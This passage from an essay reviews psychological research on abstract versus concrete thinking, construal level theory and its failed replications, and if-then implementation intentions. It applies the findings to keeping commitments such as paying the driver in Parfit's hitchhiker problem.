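A similar dispute over children may be more useful to someone deciding how to word a resolution. Bryan and others had found that young children helped more when adults asked them to "be helpers" than when adults asked them "to help". Emily Foster-Hanson and her colleagues found that when four- and five-year-olds tried to help and ran into difficulty, those who had been asked to "be helpers" helped less afterward than the others. A child who spills the milk while trying to be a helper may conclude that they aren't one, rather than that they had an accident. Dieters and smokers who take a single lapse as proof of what kind of person they are also risk trying less afterward.

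## Thinking about an act abstractly or concretely

The same act can be described concretely, as pouring the milk, or abstractly, as being a helper. pjeby relied heavily on experiments about this difference to argue that abstract decisions often fail to produce action.

### Construal level theory

In *Temporal Construal* (2003), the psychologists Trope and Liberman proposed that people represent distant events by a few abstract features that seem essential, and near events by their details. For example, someone might think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of the couple's love, but the day before, think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Psychologists call the degree of abstraction the construal level. Trope and Liberman's *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) applies the same idea to events that are far away in space, happen to other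 people, or may never happen.

The theory suggests how someone could endorse a rule in advance and resist following it when the time comes. Suppose a woman resolves to make more time for her family and invites her niece to stay next month. In an example from *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, the host first thinks of such a visit as a chance to build family bonds, but by the day before she is thinking about the preparations and her busy schedule. With invented numbers, say she values the bonding at 10 and the disruption at −8. A month ahead, she considers all of the bonding but only a quarter of the disruption. The evening before, she considers all of the disruption but only half of the bonding.

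| | Bonding she considers | Disruption she considers | How good the visit seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month before | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| The evening before | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| With everything considered | 10 | 8 | +2 |

She values bonding and dislikes disruption exactly as much as she did a month ago. Hyperbolic discounting wouldn't change her mind here, because the pleasure and trouble of a visit arrive together, so a delay reduces both in the same proportion. Discounted over D days, the visit is worth (10 − 8)/(1 + kD), which is positive for any delay. Adopting a decision theory wouldn't help her much, because it can guide how she weighs the consequences she has in mind but can't ensure that she thinks of the right ones.

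### The procrastination experiments

If people associate abstract thoughts with distant events, thinking about a task abstractly might make it seem like something to do later. In four studies, Liberman, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity*, found that participants expected an activity to happen later if its description was abstract, or if they had first considered why they would do it instead of how.

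McCrea, Liberman and colleagues (2008), in *Construal Level and Procrastination*, tested whether people would act later. In three experiments, they gave students at the University of Konstanz a short questionnaire and asked them to email their answers within three weeks. Most could collect €2.50, but only after replying. In each experiment, half the students received a version meant to make them think concretely, and the other half received one meant to make them think abstractly.

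In the first experiment, the concrete version had questions about how one would go about activities such as opening a bank account, and the abstract version had questions about what characteristics each activity implied. In the second, students either named an example of a category ("An example of a bird is...") or named the category ("A bird is an example of..."). In the third, all the students answered the same questions about the role of colour in 13 works of art, but with one of two cover sheets. One showed a close-up of a Seurat painting, with the separate dots of colour visible, and the other showed the whole painting with a note about harmony and emotion.

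| Experiment | Replied before the due date, concrete version | Replied before the due date, abstract version | Average delay, concrete version | Average delay, abstract version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 16 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 7 days | 21 days |
| Categories | 19 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 13 days | 22 days |
| Painting | 17 of 26 | 10 of 25 | 14 days | 20 days |

Across the experiments, 76 per cent of students given a concrete version of the questionnaire replied before the due date, compared with 49 per cent of the others, even though the versions differed only slightly. The two groups rated the task about equally important, difficult and pleasant, so the concrete versions don't seem to have worked by making it more appealing. In the third experiment, students found the abstract version more interesting but were still slower to return it.

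The average delays that McCrea and colleagues reported are less precise than they look. They counted each student who never replied as having taken two weeks longer than the slowest student who did. In the third experiment, students who replied took about three days on average, so the averages of 14 and 20 days differ mostly because 9 students in one group and 14 in the other never replied. The effect also shrank, with the version that students received explaining 14 per cent of the variation in delay in the first experiment, 8 per cent in the second and 4 per cent in the third. McCrea and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the predicted direction. Even so, the difference in average delay in the third experiment became significant only after they adjusted for how interesting students found the task.

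These results support pjeby's general view that concrete thinking gets people to act, but not the claim that matters most here, that people need concrete commitments when their motives conflict. McCrea and colleagues chose an easy, moderately important task to keep such conflict low, and they did not regard a prompt reply as a sign of self-control. They also mention a finding that doesn't fit the general view. Siegfried Dewitte and Willy Lens found that chronic procrastinators thought about tasks less abstractly than other people did, perhaps because they concentrated on the details until they felt overwhelmed.

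### When abstract thinking helps

Experiments on temptation have mostly found that abstract thinking helps people resist it. In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues asked people to think about either why or how they maintain good relationships, and then to squeeze a handgrip for as long as they could. Those who had thought about why, the more abstract question, held on longer. In another experiment, people who had been thinking abstractly were more willing to give up a small immediate reward for a larger, later one. According to *Impact of construal level manipulations on delay discounting*, abstract thinking has also generally seemed to help in similar studies of preferences for healthy snacks and of how people judge temptations that would interfere with studying.

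Psychologists sometimes trace this idea to Walter Mischel's work with children. In 1975, Mischel and Nancy Baker found that children resisted marshmallows better when they thought of them as puffy white clouds than as sweet and chewy. But a cloud isn't obviously a more abstract idea than a sweet, and the children may have done better because thinking about clouds didn't make them hungry.

*Moving Beyond Deliberative Control of Impulses* (2009) suggests that abstract thinking can weaken a temptation without conscious effort to control it. If so, abstract thinking would be more useful to a dieter than Holton's method of leaving the question closed, which takes effort. A general commitment would also seem more useful than pjeby thought, since a person who has adopted a principle can think about why they adopted it.

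### How both could be true

McCrea and colleagues offered a way to reconcile their results with Fujita's. When an act is unpleasant, thinking about it abstractly, in terms of its purpose, makes it seem more worthwhile. When the act is easy and there is no conflict, thinking about it this way adds little and makes it seem less urgent. A scientist who has agreed to review a paper could see the job as "writing a page of comments" or as contributing to the exchange of criticism in science. The first description should get her started sooner if she doesn't mind writing comments, but the second may work better if she hates it.

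Schmeichel, Vohs and Duke (2010), in *Self-Control at High and Low Levels of Mental Construal*, had a different explanation. They thought concrete thinking helps when something in the surroundings prompts the right act, because the person needs to pay attention to what is in front of them. They thought abstract thinking helps when the person has to keep the goal in mind without a prompt, as a dieter does.

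In one experiment, 99 students chose their most important value and wrote down either four reasons for pursuing it or four ways of doing so. They then watched a series of numbers on a screen and pressed a button whenever a number appeared twice in a row, unless it turned red. In this version, students who had written about ways of pursuing their value were better at holding back. Other students had to hold back only on every third red number, and among them, those who had written about reasons did better.

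Schmeichel and colleagues predicted this result, but each of the four groups had only about 25 students. The harder version also required students to keep count of the red numbers, which isn't much like remembering why one is on a diet.

The two explanations have different implications for an unpleasant act with a clear prompt, such as swallowing a bitter medicine when a phone alarm sounds. McCrea and colleagues' account implies that thinking about the purpose of the medicine would help more, while Schmeichel and colleagues' seems to imply that thinking about how to take it would. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a pleasant or an unpleasant task, with or without an alarm, and having them think about either why or how they would do it. They would need to record both when people started the task and how worthwhile they thought it was.

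If abstract thinking works by making the goal seem more valuable, it should raise those ratings and help mainly with the unpleasant task. If it works by helping people keep the goal in mind, it should help mainly when there is no alarm, whether or not the ratings change. Concrete thinking should get people started sooner without making the task seem more worthwhile, as it appeared to do in Konstanz.

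### What the replications found

All these explanations depend on the original effects being real. In 2015, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined the published experiments on construal level theory and found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024, they found far more positive results than such small experiments should have produced. After they corrected for this bias, the effect was close to zero. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had already concluded that there was no credible evidence for construal effects, and its author offered the post as a prediction for a large replication then being planned.

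*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that replication, which involved 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Participants read a list of activities, such as locking a door, and chose between a concrete description of each ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Some imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. Calderon and colleagues copied this experiment on time and another on physical distance from published studies, and designed the other two themselves. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people described distant activities more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

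| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 |
| Space | A new flat nearby, or in a distant city | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 |
| Social | A person like you, or unlike you | none | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend who has a 95 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of moving house | none | 0.03 |

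Of the four effects, only the effect of time was distinguishable from zero in the predicted direction. On average, people chose about a third of one extra abstract description out of 19. The social effect was the opposite of what the theory predicted, but the abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering, and people chose flattering ones for people like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues accounted for this, the social effect disappeared.

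An experiment would need nearly 5,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for time. The median earlier experiment had 70, few enough that chance alone can produce large differences.

After Calderon and colleagues published the final version of their replication in April 2026, defenders of the theory replied in the same journal. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticises the replication for including inattentive participants and non-native speakers of the test language, for faulty translations, and for confusing or weak ways of suggesting distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* also questions the measurements but focuses more on how psychologists should revise a theory after such a result.

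Some of these criticisms are reasonable. About one participant in six failed a check that they had understood the instructions. Excluding them barely changed the estimated effect of time, though it was then no longer distinguishable from zero. The results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, and neither country nor language made a detectable difference, so bad translations are unlikely to be the main problem. A small effect of time may well exist. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found that people sorted words faster when abstract words shared a key with words about the future and concrete words shared one with words about the present. The pattern was largely absent for words about the past, an absence the theory doesn't predict.

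Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, not whether abstract thinking changes what people do, so their results count most directly against the explanation of why the niece's host changes her mind. She may still change it, perhaps for a simpler reason, such as having imagined that she would be less busy next month. McCrea's and Fujita's findings could still hold, because their experiments changed how people thought without relying on distance. When experimenters directly ask people to think more abstractly, scores on the questionnaire about locking doors and similar activities do change strongly, by 1.42 standard deviations.

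A broader check gives little reason to expect these findings to replicate. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports replications of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory, with 6,513 participants in all, 2.5 times as many as in the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10. McCrea's three experiments had 135 students in total, and Schmeichel's had 99, so they are the kind of study that has usually failed. They are too weak a basis for choosing how to word a commitment.

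That removes much of the experimental support pjeby claimed in 2009, but it doesn't refute pjeby's advice. Specific commitments might work for reasons unrelated to construal levels. For example, Mowshowitz's rule about one pizza place left him little to interpret, and an if-then plan gives a person a cue for acting.

### Should the distant view win?

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Beware Commitment*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the problem may lie in committing to a plan rather than in failing to carry it out. He cites research on policies and personal plans that people felt they should support but didn't much want, such as one on petrol prices and one on exercise. People supported these more strongly when the plans would take effect in two years than when they would take effect as soon as possible. Hanson concludes that committing further in advance gives people's ideals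 more control over what they do, which he thinks could be a mistake.

Hanson's reason is a theory about how human minds evolved. Our ancestors benefited from sincerely presenting themselves as honourable, and also from acting selfishly where nobody would notice. Thinking about distant matters helped them appear honourable, while thinking about near ones helped them act selfishly. Foragers had few ways to enforce promises, so they lost little by having noble intentions. Farming societies could enforce promises, but did so only for a limited set of standard commitments. Hanson notes that even now few people sign contracts that would penalise them for failing to lose weight. He takes this as a sign that people want to talk about their ideals without giving those ideals much more control over what they do, and he warns against crude attempts to change this balance.

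The evidence he quotes has other explanations. One Overcoming Bias reader pointed out that it is sensible to prefer a rise in petrol prices in two years to one now, because the delay gives people time to buy a more efficient car or move closer to work. Dieting also fits the theory poorly. A commenter on another Overcoming Bias post argued that dieters are often painfully aware that their short-term and long-term wishes conflict, and that losing weight mostly benefits the dieter, so a diet is an odd way to impress others. The evolutionary story is speculative, and it relies on the contrast between near and distant thinking that the replications have cast doubt on.

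Another reader thought Hanson had drawn the wrong conclusion from what people do. People's immediate wishes usually win, but perhaps only because strong long-term commitments are hard to make. If they were easy, the reader argued, people would make them when thinking ahead and would live up to their ideals much more often. Evolution may have favoured the present arrangement, but people needn't aim at what evolution selected for. A third reader doubted that there is any fact about which set of wishes is the real one. This seems a sound objection both to inferring people's real wishes from what they do now and to assuming that the wishes they have when planning are the real ones.

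Hanson's example of a commitment that goes too far is Yudkowsky's hope of giving a very powerful machine a permanent summary of humanity's best ideals. When a critic objected to that description, Hanson acknowledged that Yudkowsky's proposal was to do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which rules out mistakes by definition. But he replied that somebody would still have to fill in many details, and would probably do so too idealistically. Schmied's great commitment has a similar weakness, since a person still has to work out what it requires.

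The most useful reply came from someone who planned to go to the gym three mornings a week. One Sunday they got home unexpectedly late. An unbreakable contract would have forced them to go the next morning, when they would have got little out of it, but they said it would also have made them watch the clock more carefully on Sunday night. They were better informed on Monday morning than when they made the plan, because they had not foreseen the late night. But judging the plan only by that Monday leaves out the contract's effect on Sunday night.

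Committing in advance can be a mistake, as the invented figures for the niece's visit show. If the bonding is worth 10 and the disruption takes away 8, the visit is worth having, and a host who had committed herself would be right to go through with it. If the disruption takes away 12, the visit isn't worth having, even counting all the bonding. But from a month away she considers only a quarter of the disruption, so the visit still seems worth 10 − 3 = 7, and she would gladly commit herself to something that is bad by her own standards. She could guard against this by picturing the evening before the visit in detail when she sends the invitation, and committing herself only if she still wants her niece to come.

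## If-then plans and automatic action

The host could picture the evening before her niece's visit in detail and still want her to come, but never clear her own diary. Psychologists call such failures the intention-behaviour gap. People act on their good intentions only 53 per cent of the time, according to *Implementation Intentions*, a summary on the US National Cancer Institute's website.

The strength of an intention predicts what people do. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 across many kinds of behaviour, so intentions account for about 28 per cent of the variation. But a correlation can overstate the effect of intentions, because someone who already runs every week will probably both intend to run and keep running. A better test is to strengthen the intentions of a randomly chosen group and compare their behaviour with everyone else's.

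*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions strengthened by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than about 75 per cent of the control group, but outperformed only about 64 per cent. McDermott contrasts this with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, who found a weaker link for exercise. Even 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, since a talk that strengthens them can also change behaviour in other ways, such as by reminding people of something they had forgotten.

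Anyone who reads the arguments for functional decision theory and resolves to follow it has strengthened an intention. These figures suggest that their behaviour will change too, but by less than they would expect.

### Tying an act to a cue

In 1993 the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a way to narrow the gap. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) traces his proposal to an old dispute between Kurt Lewin, who thought an intention works like a need pressing to be satisfied, and Narziss Ach, who thought it was only a mental link between a situation and a response. Gollwitzer suggested that people have both kinds of intention. He called the first kind goal intentions, such as "I want to eat more fruit", and the second kind implementation intentions, or if-then plans, such as "If I am looking for a snack, then I will eat an apple first".

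To make an if-then plan, a person with a goal picks a cue, such as a good opportunity or an expected obstacle, and ties one act to it in an "if-then" sentence. They often repeat the sentence a few times. According to Gollwitzer, the cue then becomes easier to notice, and when it appears the act begins with little deliberation. He calls this "strategic automaticity" because the person deliberately sets up a response that later runs by itself.

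If he is right, if-then plans solve a problem for Holton's account of willpower, which relies on habits. People can't form habits for situations they never meet, but with an if-then plan they could prepare a habit-like response in a few seconds, before meeting the situation.

One piece of evidence that people notice the cue more easily is an experiment from *Action control by implementation intentions* (2007). In it, 56 students listened to a story and typed the first letter of every five-letter word they heard. All of them knew that "mouse" and "Laura" would come up, but only some made an if-then plan for each.

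| Five-letter words that students caught | Goal only | If-then plans |
|---|---|---|
| "Mouse" and "Laura" | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| Other words | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Total | 32.1 | 32.0 |

The plans made students better at catching the two words but worse at catching the others, so the total number of words caught was almost the same. In this task, at least, the plans shifted students' attention but didn't increase it.

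Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997) tested whether a planned act starts quickly by having people listen to someone making racist remarks. Those who had planned when to object did so sooner than those who had only the goal of objecting.

A response that needs little deliberation should also work when the mind is busy or impaired. Brandstaetter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) found that if-then plans helped opiate addicts in withdrawal and patients with schizophrenia. The plans also helped students who had to press a button for certain items while doing a second, demanding task. In related work, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) found that if-then plans sped up the responses of patients with frontal lobe damage, even though these patients were poor at deliberating about which goal to choose.

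Other researchers have had less success. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* describes an experiment in which people had to remember to do something when a cue appeared. Plans helped only when people had little else to think about. Under a heavier load, the cue no longer seemed to trigger the act. *Improving children's ability to remember intentions*, a review, describes it as still unclear whether if-then plans make people automatically recall what they meant to do. Pressing a button for an obvious item may need less attention than spotting a cue in the middle of other work. "Automatic" therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and a person who relies on a plan at a hectic moment should choose a cue that is hard to miss.

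### How large is the effect?

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, most of the control groups also had a goal, so the 0.65 is roughly what a concrete plan adds to a general aim, which makes the result more impressive.

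In 2024 Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer repeated the meta-analysis with 642 tests. The table gives their results as reported in The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*.

| Estimate | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 94 tests (2006) | 0.65 |
| 642 tests (2024), all outcomes | 0.36 |
| The same, behaviour change only | 0.27 |
| All outcomes, first correction for publication bias | 0.35 |
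| All outcomes, second correction for publication bias | 0.15 |

The first correction, called trim-and-fill, adds the small studies with weak results that seem to be missing. The second averages over several models of how journals select results, and is probably more reliable, because trim-and-fill often corrects too little. Its estimate is 0.15, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.22, so some effect remains after correction, unlike the effect of distance on abstract thinking. But an effect of 0.15 would mean that the average planner does better than only 56 per cent of people without a plan, compared with 74 per cent for an effect of 0.65. The 0.15 also combines effects on behaviour with effects on thoughts and feelings. The uncorrected effect on behaviour was below the overall average, so the corrected effect on behaviour may be below 0.15.

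Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, nonetheless remain positive about what plans do for thinking, feeling and acting, and they concentrate on which plans work best. The 2024 figures suggest that format and rehearsal matter. In *Implementation Intentions*, the consultant Chou gives an average effect of 0.43 for plans in a true if-then format and 0.29 for simple schedules, and 0.45 for rehearsed plans and 0.33 for unrehearsed ones. In one experiment that Bieleke and colleagues describe, 557 young adults made plans to eat more fruit and vegetables. Those told to use the if-then format increased their intake by 66 per cent more than those who could write their plans however they liked.

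Plans also work better for people who strongly want the result, and they add more when the task is hard. Chou reports that students surveyed by Gollwitzer and Brandstatter completed 62 per cent of their difficult projects when they had a plan and 22 per cent when they didn't. For easy projects, the figures were 84 and 78 per cent. Chou calls this an experiment, but Gollwitzer and Brandstatter describe it as correlational, and students may have made plans mainly for the projects they cared about most. Their second study is better evidence because they gave every student the same difficult goal and told half of them to make a plan. The results were similar.

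People who write their own plans often write weak ones. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 42 studies with nearly 13,000 children and found an average effect of 0.31, or 0.18 without the most extreme results. In most of the studies, the experimenters supplied the plans or examples of them. In two studies that assessed the quality of plans children wrote themselves, only the good plans helped.

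A child can also carry out a plan every time and benefit little if its cue is rare. Breitwieser and Reinelt imagine a child who plans to eat an apple during a favourite television programme that airs only once a week. The child eats the apple every time the programme is on, but eats hardly any more fruit overall.

### Outside the laboratory

Three field trials illustrate how much results vary. All three used official or computerised records, so participants could not inflate the figures by exaggerating what they had done.

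| Trial | With a planning prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening, 114 women in England | 92% attended | 69% attended |
| Voting, 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania | 43.8% voted | 42.9% voted |
| Exercise, 877 members of a gym in the American Midwest | 2.3 visits in two weeks | 2.6 visits in two weeks |

In the screening trial, women wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment. The Behavioral Scientist points out that both groups were already keen to attend, and that only half of the women who received questionnaires returned them. In the voting trial, callers asked people when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing before. Many people never answered the phone. Among those who did, the estimated effect on turnout was 4.1 percentage points, but the comparison was with people who got no call, so some of the effect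 may come from the reminder.

The gym trial is the most informative failure. One group marked the days and hours when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and could have these times added to their calendars. The control group marked when they had exercised in the previous two weeks. Planning did not increase visits, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 2 per cent. Members who planned were more than twice as likely to go on a day they had marked as on any other, so they had not filled in the form carelessly. They seem to have predicted their visits quite well without increasing them.

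Choosing hours on a grid is not quite an if-then plan, so a better-worded prompt might have had more effect. But *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* also reports no benefit in two randomised trials where people both planned exercise and imagined doing it.

One explanation is that plans help more with single acts than with repeated ones. A person who exercises regularly already has a routine, and a visit on a planned day may replace one on another day. This explanation fits an earlier trial, in which prompts for flu vaccination worked at clinics that offered it on only one day but not at clinics that offered it on several.

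The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review by Presseau and colleagues in which planning changed health behaviour by 0.14 to 0.37 standard deviations when researchers measured it objectively, and by 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported it themselves. Laboratory tests don't rely on self-reports, but they create another problem because the cue usually appears within minutes, the act takes less than a second, and participants have nothing else to do.

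Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015) defend planning prompts as cheap and simple, and say they work partly by helping people remember a task at the right moment. That is a good reason to use them for vaccinations, but it is less encouraging for someone who worries about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a person facing that choice will not have forgotten about the million dollars.

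### A plan for Parfit's hitchhiker

Suppose the man in the desert has resolved to follow the theory that recommends paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. At his front door, he has to remember the theory, recognise that it applies, work out what it recommends and do it. He could instead make this plan while the driver is still deciding whether to give him a lift: "If the car stops outside my house, then I will fetch $1,000 from my desk and hand it to the driver."

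This plan has some of the features that help in the experiments. He needs to act only once, he can hardly miss the cue, and he badly wants to get home. He also doesn't need to calculate anything when the car stops. This is the main advantage for a causal agent, because if it did calculate, it would conclude that paying now gains it nothing.

Even a small effect would justify spending ten seconds on an if-then sentence. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would raise a 50 per cent chance of paying to 56 per cent. With Greene's numbers, being a man who would pay is worth $799,100 more than being one who would not. If the driver predicts as well as Greene assumes, the extra six percentage points are worth 0.06 × $799,100, or about $48,000.

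If-then plans serve goals, and Bieleke and colleagues describe their automatic effect as depending on the goal. The hitchhiker's plan may therefore fail, because he has already achieved his goal by the time he reaches his house. The toxin puzzle has the same difficulty, but vaccinations don't. The memory experiment in which plans helped only people with little else to think about offers a little evidence on this point. After the task was over, those same people were more likely than others to keep responding to the cue. The researchers counted this as an error, but the hitchhiker needs to keep responding to his cue, because he has to carry out an act that has already served its purpose.

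A needless response in a memory test does no harm, however, whereas paying costs the hitchhiker $1,000. Legrand and colleagues studied what happens when a planned act has a drawback, in three experiments with 240 students that Bieleke and colleagues summarise. Students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible, and one matching card always appeared before the others. Picking it was the fastest way to answer but had a consequence they disliked. The table shows how often they picked it in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

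| Consequence | Goal only | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| An unpleasant noise | 73.6%, then 60.2% | 72.4%, then 70.0% |
| Having to press a key repeatedly | 73.4%, then 63.4% | 73.8%, then 76.6% |
| Losing money | 59.9%, then 39.0% | 72.1%, then 30.5% |

Students with a plan put up with the noise and the extra key presses, but when the act cost them money, they gave it up at least as readily as students without a plan. Bieleke and colleagues see this as a strength, because people with a plan can still abandon a goal that costs too much. It is bad for the hitchhiker, though, because a driver who knew of these results might well leave him in the desert.

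He also has more time to change his mind than the students had. An automatic start might get him out of the car, but he still has to walk to the desk, count the money and walk back.

### Cases the plan did not name

The hitchhiker's plan mentions his house, his desk and a car stopping, so it does not apply if the driver instead drops him at a petrol station near his home and asks for a bank transfer. His original resolution to follow a theory does cover this case.

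An if-then plan can make people do worse when they meet a different opportunity from the one they planned for. In an experiment that Bieleke and colleagues describe, 102 students answered questions about various websites and also had to find out the actor Bill Murray's year of birth. Some planned to look it up when they reached the film database IMDb. They did better than the others if they came to IMDb, but worse if Wikipedia was the only site where they could have found the answer.

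In *More than planned* (2018), Bieleke and three colleagues tested several kinds of situations that a plan didn't cover. In their third experiment, students sorted shapes by pressing keys, and some made an if-then plan for one of the shapes.

| Shape on the screen | Goal only: response time, errors | If-then plan: response time, errors |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the plan | 721 ms, 2.7% | 624 ms, 3.8% |
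| Looks similar, needs the same key | 728 ms, 4.8% | 656 ms, 4.5% |
| Looks similar, needs a different key | 826 ms, 5.7% | 796 ms, 9.5% |
| Looks different, needs the same key | 845 ms, 9.5% | 816 ms, 16.3% |
| Looks different, needs a different key | 816 ms, 6.8% | 772 ms, 7.7% |

The benefit extended to similar shapes that needed the same key. But students with a plan made more mistakes when a similar shape needed a different key, and when a different-looking shape needed the planned key. The hitchhiker could make both mistakes. He may fail to pay at the petrol station because it doesn't look like the situation he planned for. If the driver has stolen his luggage, the situation still looks like the one he planned for, so he may hand over the money before considering whether he still owes it.

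Drivers in a simulator showed a similar pattern. Brewster and colleagues had 139 people make plans for avoiding speeding, such as using a lower gear after getting stuck behind a slow vehicle. The plans reduced speeding in the situations they specified and in very similar ones. Plans that specified quite different situations, such as traffic lights turning red, did not reduce speeding, even though the planned action would have helped.

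Making a plan for every case may weaken all of the plans. Bieleke and colleagues cite studies in which people who planned for several situations, or who added a "Plan B", benefited less. A broader cue may be better. Epton and Armitage gave 133 office workers a list of ten ways to keep themselves active. Some workers linked these to specific obstacles, such as the gym being closed, while others linked them to a single general obstacle, being tempted not to exercise. Two months later both groups reported more activity, and the kind of cue made no difference.

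This result counts against pjeby's view that the circumstances had to be concrete. The acts were concrete in both groups, though, and the workers reported their own activity. The study also had so few workers that it could have missed a real difference. It suggests that people can be fairly general about when they will act if they are specific about what they will do.

### Can one plan produce the others?

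pjeby left open whether someone could commit to a rule that included the steps for winning over System 1 in each case. In the language of if-then plans, the question is whether the "then" part can be an instruction to stop and make a concrete commitment.

The response in an if-then plan can be an instruction to think in a certain way. Wieber and colleagues divided 117 students into groups of three, and each group played a city council in charge of building a kindergarten. The news about the project got worse in each of three rounds. Every group wanted to decide well and resolved to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier spending. Half of the groups tied this resolution to a cue, the moment before making an investment decision. Bieleke and colleagues report that groups without the cue failed to adjust their spending to the news, while groups with it cut back.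 A second experiment gave the same result.

This is close to the comparison needed to test pjeby's claim about general commitments. Both sets of groups had adopted the same principle, a version of the rule about ignoring sunk costs, but only one set had decided when to apply it. The first experiment had only 39 groups, and they played with imaginary money. Still, the result suggests that general commitments may fail more because they lack a cue than because they are worded abstractly.

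Doerflinger and colleagues found something similar with 102 students playing simplified poker. Students who had planned to think carefully when the situation looked unfavourable were quicker to stop investing as their chances got worse.

Prompting people to reflect does not always protect a commitment. In another experiment by Bieleke's group, players in an ultimatum game planned to tell themselves either "Use your brain!" or "Listen to your guts!" Those who planned to use their brains accepted more of the offers that gave them 3 points or fewer out of 20. Once an offer is made, a player gains more by accepting than by refusing, but someone whom others expect to refuse may get better offers. Similarly, a causal agent at the front door would decide to keep its money if it thought carefully.

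So the plan has to prompt the right kind of thought early enough. Someone like the hitchhiker could adopt the plan "If someone offers me help now in return for something later, then I will say exactly when, where and how I will do my part." He meets this cue in the desert, while he still has everything to gain from paying, and it leads him to form the plan about the car and the desk. The general plan would also cover the petrol station, provided he and the driver agreed on it beforehand. It applies to offers from neighbours, colleagues and lenders too, so it covers many more situations than any single concrete plan.

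A plan to make a plan would not cover every case in which an earlier commitment would have been useful. A blackmailer predicts how the victim will respond before making the threat. A victim who has only a plan to make a plan will decide what to do after the threat arrives, when paying already looks better than refusing, and may well decide to pay. A plan for threats should therefore specify refusing.

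Schmied's great commitment can also be put in if-then form: "If it would have been good to commit beforehand, then I will do what I would have committed to." But nobody can see or hear that cue. The Behavioral Scientist gives "If I have time, then I will study" as an example of a plan that leaves the hardest decision open. Schmied's plan leaves two decisions open, because the person has to work out both whether the cue is present and what to do about it.

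No study seems to have tested a plan whose only instruction is to make another commitment. Breitwieser and Reinelt found very few studies that taught children to use planning as a general strategy, instead of giving them a plan or asking them to make one. The closest technique for adults is mental contrasting with implementation intentions, in which people imagine something they want, identify what stands in the way, and make an if-then plan for it. It shows that people can learn a general procedure for producing concrete plans. However, they usually use it when they sit down to plan, while pjeby's version would require them to use it whenever the right kind of case came up.

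### Does a stronger temptation need a more detailed plan?

If pjeby was right that the detail needed grows with the temptation, specific plans should help most against strong temptations. Several findings suggest they do. Plans helped much more with difficult projects than with easy ones, and Breitwieser and Reinelt found larger effects in younger children and, in some of their analyses, in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who find it harder to control their impulses.

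Part of this pattern arises because a plan has little room to improve results when few people fail without one. In one smoking prevention study that Breitwieser and Reinelt discuss, only 3 of 53 adolescents in the control group took up smoking. A task can also be hard without involving temptation. A student may fail to finish a difficult essay because it is long, even if there is nothing else they would rather do.

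These studies also compare having a plan with having none, so they provide little evidence about how much detail a plan needs. Testing pjeby's claim would require an experiment that varied both the detail of the plans and the strength of the temptation. Among the office workers, only the detail of the cue varied, and more detail made no difference.

When people are under strain, the response they plan may matter more than how detailed the plan is. Students in an endurance task planned to ignore the strain when it got too much and tell themselves to keep going. They lasted no longer than the other students and ended up more exhausted, at 9.4 against 8.2 on a scale where 10 meant maximal exertion. Bieleke and colleagues suggest that planning to ignore a feeling may bring it to mind. Competitive tennis players chose their own obstacles and responses the day before a match, and they, their coaches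 and their teammates rated their play as better than usual. A dieter would probably do better planning to order coffee when the dessert menu comes than planning to ignore the desserts, even if the second plan listed every dessert.

The students who lost money by picking the early card are the clearest evidence against relying on detailed plans. Their plan named the cue and the act precisely, and it helped them put up with small annoyances, but not with the loss. More detail would not have reduced that loss, and it would not reduce what the hitchhiker loses by paying.

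## Removing or penalising the other options

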